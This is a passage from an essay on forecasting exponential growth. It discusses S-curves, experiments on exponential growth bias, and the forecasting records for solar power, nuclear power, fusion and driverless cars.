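Technologies resemble epidemics in that growth leads to more growth and people react to it. A government can tighten a lockdown, and investors can put more money into a technology whose growth is slowing or abandon it. The past growth rate therefore reflects conditions that may change. The Spanish example also shows that slower growth need not lead to a ceiling. A technology that once doubled every year may then double every three years for decades. A logistic fit excludes this possibility because it assumes a ceiling.

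An epidemic's upper limit is easier to estimate than a technology's. An epidemic cannot infect more people than there are. If epidemiologists know how many people each infected person infects at the start, they can often also estimate what share of the population must be immune before the disease begins to die out. If people mix at random and each infected person initially infects three others, that share is two-thirds. Nobody has a comparable figure for the highest useful performance of a new kind of battery or computer program. The number of households that could buy a product limits its adoption, but not how good the product can become.

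Knowing the population did not help much in Spain, however, because the restrictions stopped the first wave long before the virus ran out of people to infect. Even when the ceiling is known, something else may stop growth before it gets there.

Epidemiologists get new figures every day, but *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, a study of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, could identify turning points only five to ten days after they had happened. One of them marked the start of a second wave, after the first had levelled off. If a technology forecaster needed the same number of yearly readings, the delay would be five to ten years.

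### Stacked S-curves and the air speed record

Technologies can also start growing again when one generation replaces another. Each generation may follow its own S-curve while overall performance keeps rising. Suppose each generation has a ceiling ten times higher than the last, and a new one matures every ten years. Performance then grows tenfold per decade, doubling about every three years, even though each generation levels off.

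Progress can seem to be ending shortly before a new generation of technology replaces the old one. Modis calculated that succession is smoothest when the new generation has completed 3% of its growth curve as the old one reaches about 90%. At that point the old generation has almost stopped improving and the new one is still in its slow early phase.

Aircraft went through several such generations. By the early 1940s, according to Plane & Pilot, propeller aircraft were already close to their limits. Jet engines and swept wings then took aircraft to more than twice the speed of sound. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* puts the average increase at 26 km/h a year up to the last record before the one set by the British jet Fairey Delta 2, and at 208 km/h a year from then until 1965. AI Impacts equates the jump to the Delta 2's 1956 record to 19 years of earlier progress.

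A forecaster who fitted an S-curve to propeller aircraft in 1942 might have found the right ceiling for propellers and still been badly wrong about aircraft. Later, it was just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that speeds would keep rising at the same rate. The speed record was about 3,330 km/h in 1965, and at 208 km/h a year it would have passed 5,600 km/h by 1976. In July 1976 an SR-71, an American reconnaissance jet, reached 3,530 km/h, which remains the record for crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines. These speeds rose roughly linearly rather than exponentially, so they illustrate how one generation of technology replaces another, but not how exponential growth ends.

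A slowdown in the data may therefore mean that one generation of the technology is reaching its limit, that the whole technology is, or neither. Which of these is true depends on whether a successor exists and whether anyone will pay to develop it, and past performance contains little information about either.

The saying that every exponential becomes an S-curve is therefore true but of little use for predicting when growth will slow. It applies equally to both technologies in the table, whose turning points are thirteen years apart. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects forecasts that assumed a trend was about to flatten. For example, United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that the decline in birth rates would slow in countries where they were falling, but each time it continued at the same pace. The post also includes an S-curve fitted to AI time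 horizons in early 2026.

### Physical limits, budgets and other outside knowledge

A physical limit is the most direct way to supply the missing ceiling. A solar panel that turns 20% of sunlight into electricity can double its efficiency only twice more before approaching 100%, whatever its past growth looked like. Even a rough limit helps date the turning point. If the ceiling is K and the current level is f, roughly log2(K/f) doublings remain before the turning point, so a tenfold error in K moves the date by only 3.3 doubling times. The forecaster must still allow for growth that slows earlier or later than a logistic curve would. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* suggests extending the pure exponential to the known ceiling and then estimating how far the real turning point will lag behind it.

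A limit is useful to a forecaster only if it applies to the quantity they care about. A solar panel's efficiency cannot exceed 100%, but its price can keep falling long after its efficiency levels off.

Budgets can set a limit much sooner than physics. If a line of research costs €10 million this year and its costs double annually, they will pass €1 billion in less than seven years. If no sponsor will pay more than that, spending can no longer grow at the same pace. How much progress then slows depends on how much of it came from spending. If half the growth rate came from larger budgets and half from better methods, progress would continue at about half its former rate.

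Engineering and economic knowledge might both have helped forecast when the air speed record would stop rising. Astral Codex Ten argues that an engineer could have worked out that the last generation of engines would reach its limit at around 3,500 km/h, and an economist could have seen that no country had enough reason to pay for the next generation. When nobody understands what drives a trend, the post uses the Lindy rule, which bases a forecast only on how long the trend has lasted.

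Knowing roughly when growth will slow can also help. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, found that estimates of an outbreak's final size did not stabilize until slightly after the turning point. But mosquitoes spread Zika, and their numbers fall sharply from May each year, so the turning point would probably come before May 2016. Once the researchers fixed a plausible date for it, their estimates of the final size converged as they added data.

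Knowing the growth rate from an independent source may also improve an estimate of the ceiling, though the evidence for this is weaker. Sandberg and colleagues simulated five noisy readings from before the turning point of a curve with a ceiling of 1. Over 500 trials, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. But they had assumed in advance that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The true ceiling is the middle of that range, so an average close to 1 partly reflects the starting assumption. They also warn that a single trial is far less certain than the average.

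## Experiments on how people judge exponential growth

Even a forecaster who knew that a quantity would keep growing at a fixed rate would have to work out how large it would become. People who do this in their heads tend to underestimate the answer, an error known as exponential growth bias. Since the 1970s, researchers have found this bias in judgments about number series, savings accounts and epidemics. It is much less certain that the bias also explains low forecasts for young technologies.

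### Number series, duckweed and savings

Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first experiment on the bias in 1975. They showed people growing series, for example of pollution levels, as numbers or graphs and asked them to continue the growth by intuition. Willem Wagenaar and Han Timmers later summarised the results in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978). If a series grows as e^(bx), people continue it roughly as though it grew as

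α · e^(βbx)

where α is about 1 and β is typically below 0.2. With β at 0.2, a person treats ten doublings as if they were two, and expects fourfold growth where the true figure is 1,024-fold. As the title of the 1978 paper indicates, showing people more of the series did not help.

In 1979 Wagenaar and Timmers replaced the numbers with duckweed spreading across a pond, and people still underestimated the growth, so discomfort with numbers can't be the whole explanation. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) reports that these people did expect exponential growth, but with too small an exponent.

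The best evidence on how common the bias is comes from an online experiment with 569 American adults, reported in Levy and Tasoff's *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016). In a typical question, one asset starts at $100 and grows by 10% per period, another does not grow, and participants had to say what the second must be worth for the two to be equal after 20 periods. The correct answer is $673, but someone who forgets that interest earns interest adds $10 twenty times and says $300. Participants had a week to answer, could use a calculator or ask a friend, and earned up to 80 cents per question for accuracy.

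Levy and Tasoff described each person's answers with a single number, α (unrelated to the α above). At an interest rate i, a person with accuracy α expects one dollar to grow after T periods to

(1 + αi)^T + (1 - α)iT

An α of 1 gives correct compounding, and an α of 0 gives a straight line. The median α was 0.53, equivalent to answering about $375 to the question above. A third of participants had an α of 0, and only 4% were almost exactly right. Three-quarters could work out the growth over a single period, so their trouble was with compounding. More educated participants did no better.

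People also overestimate how well they judge exponential growth, so they have little reason to check their wrong intuitions. *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants overestimated their ability to answer questions about exponential growth, even with a spreadsheet.

The bias may cost households money. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, used American surveys from 1977 and 1983. Respondents estimated how much they would repay in total for a $1,000 purchase over twelve monthly instalments, and then the interest rate this implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 might say 20%, but the true rate is about 35%, because the borrower has the full $1,000 only for the first month. About 98% of respondents put the rate too low. More biased households borrowed more and saved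 less, even after Stango and Zinman allowed for many other differences between households.

Levy and Tasoff point out that this survey question is a rough measure of the bias, because it requires several calculations and respondents weren't paid for correct answers. But their own ten questions gave a similar result. Fully accurate people held 55–90% more assets than fully biased people of similar income, education and age. Both findings are correlations, and could arise because people who save more get more practice with compound interest.

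COVID-19 let researchers test how people judge real exponential growth. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to guess the total number of US cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so on average participants underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Doubts about the future cannot explain this, because the question was about the past. But some participants may not have followed the news, and a person who half remembers one figure will probably guess something similar for every day, which would also understate the growth. Lammers and colleagues also cite earlier experiments that found the bias in mathematically sophisticated people and in people with relevant experience.

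### Straight lines, weak exponents and anchors

Suppose people see a quantity go from 4 to 8 to 16 and estimate its value five steps later. Several explanations of the bias predict different estimates.

| How a person continues 4, 8, 16 | Value five steps later |
|---|---|
| Doubles it each time (correct) | 512 |
| Fits a quadratic curve | 116 |
| Adds 8 each time | 56 |
| Multiplies by 1.15 each time (β = 0.2) | 32 |

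Another explanation is anchoring, in which people start from the current value of 16 and adjust upwards too little. This could produce almost any answer between 16 and 512, so it is hard to test.

Several explanations can fit the same answers, so they are difficult to tell apart. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, reanalysed another researcher's experiment and argued that a polynomial (the family of curves that includes the quadratic) described the answers better than a weakened exponential. A good fit would not show that people calculate this way. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, use the term "as-if" for models that only try to predict what people believe or do.

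People probably make more than one kind of mistake. Wagenaar and Timmers concluded that people misjudge how fast a series is growing and then apply the wrong growth factor consistently. But Levy and Tasoff told participants the growth rate, and a third of them still did not compound it at all.

### Which remedies work

Changing the question seems to help most. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) gave 459 Swiss university students a scenario in which a country has 974 cases of a disease. Some students read that cases grow by 26% a day, and others read that they double every three days, which is the same rate. Some estimated how many cases there would be in 30 days (about a million), and others estimated how long it would take to reach a million. Schonger and Sele asked them not to use calculators.

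| Growth described as | Question | Median answer | Share underestimating growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases in 30 days? | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases in 30 days? | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Time to a million? | 30 days (correct) | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Time to a million? | 30 days (correct) | 21% |

A forecaster can apply this by asking when a technology will become good enough to be useful, instead of how good it will be in 2040. Most people can do the arithmetic for this kind of question. Going from 974 cases to a million takes about ten doublings, so if cases double every three days, it takes about 30 days.

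People also give higher estimates when they work in steps. Lammers and colleagues told participants the current number of US cases and that it was doubling every three days, then asked what the number would be in about two weeks. Half of the participants first estimated the number at three-day intervals, and their final estimates were 173% higher than those of the other half.

The evidence on whether warnings help is mixed. In another of their experiments, a three-sentence warning about the bias made guesses more accurate, though still too low. The warning included the doubling time, which the other participants did not receive, so that number may explain much of the improvement. Schonger and Sele found that students who knew about the bias still drastically underestimated growth.

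Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), found that people also made much smaller errors when a growing series was inverted so that it fell. Even then, only about a quarter of those who saw numbers answered correctly. Inverting the series for computing would mean plotting the falling cost of a calculation instead of the rising number of calculations per dollar.

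The evidence that charts help is more mixed. Levy and Tasoff gave 185 of their participants an interactive graph of compound growth, and it made no difference. In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (2020), Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar asked people in many countries to predict COVID-19 cases from several weeks of real data. People who saw plain numbers showed less bias than those who saw a graph.

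Logarithmic charts, which turn exponential growth into a straight line, sometimes helped people forecast it in an experiment by Hutzler and colleagues. They showed 122 volunteers the first twenty days of invented epidemics and asked for the number of cases on day 30. When cases grew by an average of 31% or 34% a day, logarithmic charts led to more accurate forecasts than ordinary ones. At 36% to 38%, they were mostly no better than an ordinary chart whose axis fitted the data. Both were better than an ordinary chart with an axis running to 10,000, which squashed the early growth against the bottom.

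The accuracy at 31% may be partly luck. Growth was slowing in all the invented epidemics, so a volunteer who drew a straight line onward from the latest part of a logarithmic chart would have guessed too high. That error could have cancelled out the usual underestimate.

Logarithmic charts can also mislead. Hutzler and colleagues explained the scale to their volunteers beforehand, but a newspaper reader without that explanation may mistake the straight line for steady, undramatic growth. Even for readers who understand the scale, a small misreading can cause a large error. On a chart ten centimetres high that runs from 1 to 10,000, misjudging a height by five millimetres changes the estimate by a factor of about 1.6.

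### Do these experiments explain low technology forecasts?

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another case of humanity failing to understand exponential growth, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) makes much the same point. But Levy and Tasoff's participants knew that the interest rate would not change, so anyone who answered $300 had made a mistake. Technology forecasters don't know whether growth will continue at the same rate, and may give low forecasts because they expect it to slow.

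Better arithmetic improves a forecast only if the assumed growth rate is roughly right, as the COVID-19 experiments show. The United States had about 200,000 cases at the end of March 2020. If cases had kept doubling every three days, there would have been 6.4 million by mid-April, but the actual count was a little over 600,000. A perfectly compounded forecast would have been about ten times too high, so participants who doubted that the doubling would continue were right.

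Doubts about AI progress can likewise rest on an argument. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-curve to AI capability data and concludes that the turning point has already passed. Such fits are unreliable, but trusting one too much is a different mistake from miscalculating exponential growth in one's head.

The most direct experiments on AI are in *Unaware or Unaccepting*, a doctoral dissertation by Meikle (2018). Ordinary Americans forecast AI milestones earlier than experts had in previous surveys, although Meikle had expected the bias to make their forecasts later. The median participant gave even odds that machines could do most human jobs as well as a typical person by 2040, compared with 2045 for the experts. For a machine that could pass as human in an hour of written conversation, the dates were 2030 for participants and 2040 for experts.

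Yet when Meikle asked people recruited through the same website what $1 would become at 50% a year, 98% gave too low an answer for 20 years, and all of them did for 40. Evidently people can be very bad at compounding without predicting later dates for AI than experts do. They may not compound anything when they make these forecasts.

Even people who write about the bias can miscalculate exponential growth. The University of Kansas illustrated the bias with a penny doubled 64 times when it announced a later paper by Meikle and Bonner, *Unaware and Unaccepting*. The announcement, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* (2024), gives the result as more than 184 billion dollars. The correct figure is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much.

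### Separating miscalculation from doubt

To find out why a forecast is low, researchers would need to ask forecasters how much growth they expect each year, as well as what final level they expect. Suppose a technology stands at 1 and has been doubling every year, so that the trend puts it at 1,024 in ten years. Two forecasters both say 100. One expects five more doublings and then growth of 20% a year, which would bring it to about 80. This forecaster doubts the trend will continue, and their forecast is slightly higher than the growth they expect would produce. The other expects the doubling to continue for all ten years and has miscalculated the result.

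In general, if the implied value is what a forecaster's own yearly growth rates add up to when compounded,

trend / forecast = (trend / implied value) × (implied value / forecast)

The first factor on the right measures doubt and the second measures miscalculation. They are 12.8 and 0.8 for the doubtful forecaster, and 1 and 10.24 for the other forecaster.

Researchers could then give a randomly chosen half of the forecasters a tool that compounds their yearly rates, and let everyone revise their answers. Forecasts made with the tool should rise towards the trend if the main problem is miscalculation, but hardly change if it is doubt.

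Meikle came close to this design in one experiment with 802 people. Participants chose how intelligent computers were compared with humans or chimpanzees, and how fast computers were improving. Meikle compounded their chosen rate over 50 years and asked whether they agreed with the result. Someone who thought humans were a thousand times more intelligent than computers and chose 50% a year was told that computers would become about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans.

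On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was 4.29 for humans and 4.54 for chimpanzees. Meikle attributed the difference to people's reluctance to accept unwelcome conclusions. But the participants chose their own starting points, so the two groups may have been judging different claims. Meikle also asked how fast computers were improving at the time but not how long participants expected this to last, so they could stand by their answers and still doubt that it would go on for half a century.

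A better experiment would also ask for probabilities. Someone who sees a 60% chance that growth stops at once and a 40% chance that it continues for ten years should give a median forecast of 1, meaning no growth. If researchers recorded only that forecast, it would look like extreme bias. They could test whether such doubts were justified by using the early histories of real technologies with the names removed. They would have to include technologies that stalled, because otherwise anyone who extended every trend would score best.

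## Four technologies and their forecasts: solar power, nuclear power, fusion and driverless cars

Many forecasts about solar power, nuclear power, fusion and driverless cars are now old enough to compare with what happened. Energy analysts repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to stop, but it continued. Supporters of the other three technologies expected too much, or expected it too soon, and they were wrong for largely different reasons.

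### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes several scenarios each year in its *World Energy Outlook*. The scenario that most readers take for a forecast assumes that governments carry out the policies they have already announced. For well over a decade, this scenario projected that yearly solar installations would level off or fall almost as soon as the edition came out.

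*Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), an article on Greenpeace's news site Unearthed, compares the 2002 to 2010 editions with the 2015 market. Two pv magazine articles, *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* and *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), cover later editions. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer, who studied every edition from 1993 to 2022, described the agency's most ambitious scenario in a pv magazine column in April 2025. The figures are in gigawatts (GW); a large nuclear reactor has a capacity of about 1 GW.

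| Edition | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 to 2010 | 1 to 5 GW added in 2015 | 50 GW added |
| 2010 | 180 GW in total by 2024 | Passed in January 2015 |
| 2015 | Yearly additions below the 2013 level until at least 2035 | Analysts already expected a record 55 to 60 GW in 2015 |
| 2018 | Yearly additions falling to 90 GW by 2035 | 593 GW added in 2024 |
| 2022 (net-zero scenario) | Yearly additions peaking at 657 GW in 2040 | 593 GW added in 2024 |

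The world had 2,393 GW of solar capacity by the end of 2025, according to International Renewable Energy Agency figures reported in *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (Kizhakedath, 2026). That is thirteen times the 2010 edition's projection for 2024. The cost of installing solar had fallen by 88% in fifteen years, or about 13% a year.

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, put the comparison into a chart that became famous among energy analysts. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth?* (2017) describes an early version, for which Hoekstra used 13 editions from a 16-year period. A thick black line for actual installations climbs ever more steeply, and the agency's projections branch off it to the right, nearly flat. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*,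 observed that the agency moved the starting point up each year to match the latest data but hardly changed what came after it. (The chart also appears in Astral Codex Ten's post on S-curves, which attributes the projections to a nonexistent "World Energy Organization".)

The IEA replies that its critics have misread its scenarios. In a Q&A for its *World Energy Outlook 2020*, it wrote that none of them is a forecast. The scenario in the chart shows where existing policies would lead, and solar power outgrew it because governments later adopted stronger policies, as China did after 2007. Fatih Birol, the agency's executive director, made a similar defence in November 2015. He added that the projections for hydropower and wind had been "on the dot", as had those for solar in a scenario with strong climate policies.

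This defence has some force, because a statement about what will happen if policies stay the same is not wrong merely because policies changed. But the scenario also included a forecast of how much solar power people would install under a given policy, and the assumptions behind that forecast are inconsistent. Koomey pointed out that the cost of solar panels had fallen by 20–25% with each doubling of cumulative production. The world had about 500 GW of solar power at the end of 2018. If it then added a steady 100 GW a year for twenty years, the total would grow fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, and panels would become 40–50% cheaper. The scenario therefore required annual demand for panels to stay flat despite this fall in price.

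Policy and cost also influenced each other. Subsidies created demand, which increased production and made panels cheaper, and governments could then set higher targets for the same money. Forecasts that hold policy fixed leave out this feedback. Unearthed argued that governments had not become ten times more ambitious about solar power between 2005 and 2010, whereas the technology had become far more capable. Unearthed is a campaigning organisation's site and had an interest in the argument, but the agency's other figures support it. Even the 2022 net-zero scenario, which assumes very strong policies, peaks in 2040 at a level the market had nearly reached by 2024.

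The agency also publishes separate reports on renewable energy that it does call forecasts. Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years* shows that the agency raised these forecasts by 76% between 2020 and 2022 and attributed the last and largest increase to the energy crisis and new policies. Commercial forecasters also underestimated growth. PV Tech reports that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly solar installations to level off at 120 to 125 GW until 2024. The industry installed about 135 GW in 2020, despite the pandemic. The research firm BloombergNEF acknowledged that its forecasts had almost always been close to or well below the actual figure.

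So the underestimates were not limited to one agency or to scenarios with fixed policies. Koomey suspected that the agency's model contained arbitrary limits on how much solar and wind power a grid could absorb. If he was right, the modellers had assumed that a known obstacle would take effect too early. Grid operators do have to manage without solar power at night, but this had not yet slowed growth much.

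The IEA's latest forecast is again fairly flat. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the agency expects 3,600 GW of new solar capacity over 2026–2031, an average of 600 GW a year. This is close to the 2024 figure, although organisations count solar capacity in different ways. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer expected the market to reach 1,000 GW a year by 2030 at the latest. The IEA has repeatedly forecast an end to growth too early, but this forecast could still be right. Growth in installations has to end at some point, and Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* reports that total renewable capacity additions are falling this year.

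### Nuclear power

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a gathering of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Historians disagree about whether he meant power from fission or fusion. Utilities ordered reactors because of prices, not because of his speech.

Between 1963 and 1966 General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen nuclear plants at fixed prices that looked competitive with coal. The manufacturers lost a lot of money on them, but utilities took the prices as evidence of what a reactor cost and ordered dozens more, most of them larger than any then in operation. In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission expected the United States to have about a thousand reactors by 2000, but the country had 104 that year.

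The US Congressional Budget Office later compared the estimated and actual costs of 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977. After adjusting for inflation and excluding financing, it found that the reactors cost on average three times what their owners had first estimated. The actual cost was about twice the estimate for reactors begun in 1966 and 1967, and nearly four times the estimate for those begun in 1974 and 1975. Estimates rose over the decade, but actual costs rose faster.

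Forecasters had seen some of the causes coming and missed others.

| Obstacle | Did forecasters see it coming? |
|---|---|
| Accidents and radioactive waste | Yes. Congress limited the industry's liability for accidents in 1957 |
| Difficulty of building large, complex plants | Some engineers did |
| New safety rules during construction | Largely not |
| Slower growth in demand for electricity after 1973 | No |
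| Very high interest rates around 1980 | No |

Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, warned in a 1953 memo that reactors are simple, cheap and quick to build on paper, but complicated, expensive and late in practice. The companies that quoted low prices for reactors ten years later had access to the same experience.

Everyone knew that a reactor could have an accident, but few people's cost estimates allowed for an accident at one plant changing the safety requirements for all the others. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, regulators required changes to half-finished plants. Builders had to tear out and replace pipes and cables, and utilities paid interest on their loans for the extra years of construction.

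The nuclear industry also suffered because utilities overestimated how fast demand for electricity would grow. American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year for decades, doubling every ten years, and utilities had ordered reactors on the assumption that this would continue. After the 1973 oil crisis it grew much more slowly, and utilities cancelled more than a hundred reactors.

Nuclear construction costs need not rise everywhere. South Korea built similar plants one after another, and its later ones seem to have been cheaper than its first. France also standardised its reactors, but its costs still rose, though less than in the United States. High costs remain a problem in the United States, where the owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia planned to have two new reactors running by 2017 for about $14 billion. The reactors started in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than $30 billion.

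Nuclear power also shows that Wright's law, under which costs fall as cumulative production grows, does not always hold. Factories have made billions of solar cells, and a manufacturer that tries a new process sees the results within weeks. The world has built several hundred large power reactors, many of them to different designs, and each took years. Builders had often begun the next plant before they learned anything from the previous one.

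Forecasts of nuclear capacity stayed too high even after all this. Sven Teske of the University of Technology Sydney reviewed the *World Energy Outlooks* published since 2000 and found that they were too optimistic about nuclear power and underestimated renewables. He saw a consistent bias towards scenarios that would disrupt the fossil fuel industry as little as possible. But the agency may simply have expected both technologies to follow official plans, in which governments overestimated how quickly they could build reactors and underestimated solar power.

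### Fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The nuclei repel each other, so engineers have to heat the fuel to more than a hundred million degrees, at which point it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles. They must then hold the plasma together long enough for it to release more energy than they used to heat it. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would find a way to do this within twenty years.

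The British physicist John Lawson worked out the conditions in the same year. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, explain how researchers later combined them into a single measure of progress, the triple product:

triple product = n · T · τ

Here n is the density of the plasma in particles per cubic metre, and T is its temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), where 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees. The energy confinement time, τ, is roughly how many seconds the plasma would take to lose its heat if heating stopped. A related quantity, the gain, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put in to heat the fuel. An experiment with a gain of 1 breaks even in this narrow sense. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a practical power plant would need a gain of about 20 if it confines the plasma with magnets, and about 100 if it compresses the fuel with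 lasers.

For decades the best results came from tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that hold the plasma in a magnetic field. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) lists the tokamaks' triple products by date, and the doubling times below follow from its figures.

| Year | Tokamak | Triple product (keV · s/m³) | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
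| 1969 | T-3 (Soviet Union) | 2.0 × 10^16 | |
| 1978 | Alcator A (United States) | 2.4 × 10^19 | 0.9 years |
| 1984 | Alcator C (United States) | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.6 years |
| 1995 | TFTR (United States) | 7.9 × 10^20 | 4.0 years |

The triple product rose nearly 40,000-fold in 26 years, doubling every 1.7 years on average. According to *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* (2024), fusion researchers took pride in keeping pace with the number of circuits on a computer chip. Progress then stopped, and no tokamak in Wurzel and Hsu's list has beaten the 1995 figure. *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* describes the same stall, but puts the record at about twice that level, set by the Japanese tokamak JT-60 around 2000.

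Progress was already slowing before the record stalled, which the average rate doesn't show. The doubling time had lengthened from under one year to four. In 1995, ITER, the large international tokamak then being designed, needed a triple product about nine times higher (the current projection is 7.4 × 10^21). Researchers would have reached that level in 2000 or 2001 at the average rate since 1969, or around 2008 at the rate since 1984. Wurzel and Hsu now give 2039 as ITER's projected date. Allowing for the slowdown would have reduced the forecast's error of nearly forty years by only about seven or eight.

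Most of the remaining forecasting error came from funding and from the size of the next machine. Bigger tokamaks hold their heat for longer, so researchers who had pushed existing machines to their limits needed a much larger one. Performance cannot keep doubling every two years if each new machine takes thirty years to design and build, and *Fusion breeding and pure fusion development perceptions and misperceptions* (2022) puts ITER's design at about twenty years and its construction at well over a decade.

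Fusion also differs from chips in how its progress was funded. *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* points out that the chip industry had a competitive product to sell at each stage. Sales of one generation of chips paid for the next. A fusion experiment with a gain of 0.3, or even 3, produces nothing that anyone wants to buy, so governments had to pay for every doubling in advance. In 1976 the US government's energy research agency published a plan that set out how soon a demonstration reactor could be built at different levels of funding. At the lowest level it would never be built, and actual spending later fell below that. TFTR closed in 1997 after Congress cut the fusion budget.

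There were physical obstacles too. Tokamak researchers had always struggled with disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly becomes unstable and loses its energy, sometimes damaging the machine. If the dates in *Stellarators as a Fast Path to Fusion* (2021) are right, they discovered other difficulties only after Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan had set ITER in motion in 1985. The paper dates the limits on a tokamak's plasma density, and on how efficiently engineers can drive electric current through the plasma, to work published in 1988. Researchers became familiar with the danger of runaway electrons, which can burn through a reactor wall, still later. The paper argues for a rival design, the stellarator, so it may emphasize the tokamak's problems.

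The next big advance came in December 2022 at the National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at a small container of fuel. It ran the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than its target received. The gain, the ratio of energy released to energy received, was 1.5, and by April 2025 the facility had reached 4.13. These gains leave out the inefficiency of the lasers, which draw about 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver roughly two. The best shot released about 3% as much energy as the lasers drew from the grid.

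The triple product had tracked progress for half a century, but it fell in the facility's most successful shots because the fuel burned so vigorously that it blew itself apart sooner. Wurzel and Hsu therefore stop using the measure for laser fusion after ignition, the point at which the burn sustains itself. In 1997, the Joint European Torus reached what is still the highest gain of any tokamak, but it did not set a triple-product record either. Gain and the triple product also don't cover the engineering, such as walls that can survive years of radiation, or the price of the electricity. Wurzel and Hsu consider these as important as the physics, and note that most private fusion companies have chosen designs with worse results so far because they expect those designs to be cheaper or easier to build.

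According to *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026), no experimental fusion reactor was operating in September 2026, after more than half a century of promises that fusion was close. In 2022, *Fusion breeding and pure fusion development perceptions and misperceptions* still gave 2025 as the date for ITER's first plasma if there were no further delays, but there were. It also estimated that the ITER route would not produce power before the 22nd century. *Science of Nuclear Fusion* predicts that some newer approaches will overtake ITER. SPARC, a compact American tokamak with stronger magnets, will be an early test of this prediction. Wurzel and Hsu list it for 2027 with a projected triple product of about 6 × 10^21, nearly eight times the TFTR record.

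### Driverless cars

Companies that were developing driverless cars gave unusually precise dates, so it is easy to check them.

| Date | Forecast or goal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Chris Urmson, head of Google's project, aims for a world in which his 11-year-old son won't need a driving licence in four and a half years | Waymo, the project's successor, opens a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
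| August 2016 | Ford will have cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021 | Ford closes its driverless-car venture in 2022 |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer of Lyft expects most of the company's rides to be in self-driving cars within five years | Almost none are |
| October 2016 | Elon Musk says a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla does not make the trip by then |
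| November 2017 | General Motors will launch a driverless ride service in big cities in 2019 | It postpones the launch, and stops funding the service in 2024 |
| March 2018 | Waymo orders up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | Waymo provides over half a million trips a week in November 2026 |

These people had a reason to forecast early dates, because they were competing for investors and engineers, and a company that said "2035" would have attracted few of either. But many outsiders believed them because the cars could already drive. By 2015, Google's cars had covered long distances on public roads, with a person ready to take over.

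A short calculation shows why this was weak evidence. Suppose a car makes one serious mistake every 1,000 miles. It will complete a 20-mile demonstration without a serious mistake 98% of the time, and a passenger who takes a few rides will probably think the problem is solved. By one recent estimate, human drivers have about 4.06 crashes per million miles, or one every 246,000 miles. To match them, the car would have to become about 250 times more reliable, which takes eight halvings of its error rate. That would take eight years after the demonstration if engineers halved the rate every year, or sixteen if they halved it every two years.

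The halvings may also get harder. Once engineers have dealt with common situations such as traffic lights and lane changes, the remaining mistakes come from many rare ones. In his 2015 talk, Urmson described a car that had met a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck around the road. Engineers knew that strange things happen on roads, but they misjudged how many kinds there were and how much driving it would take to find them. A situation that arises once in a million miles will turn up about ten times in ten million miles of testing, and fixing the car's response to it may remove only a tiny share of the total risk.

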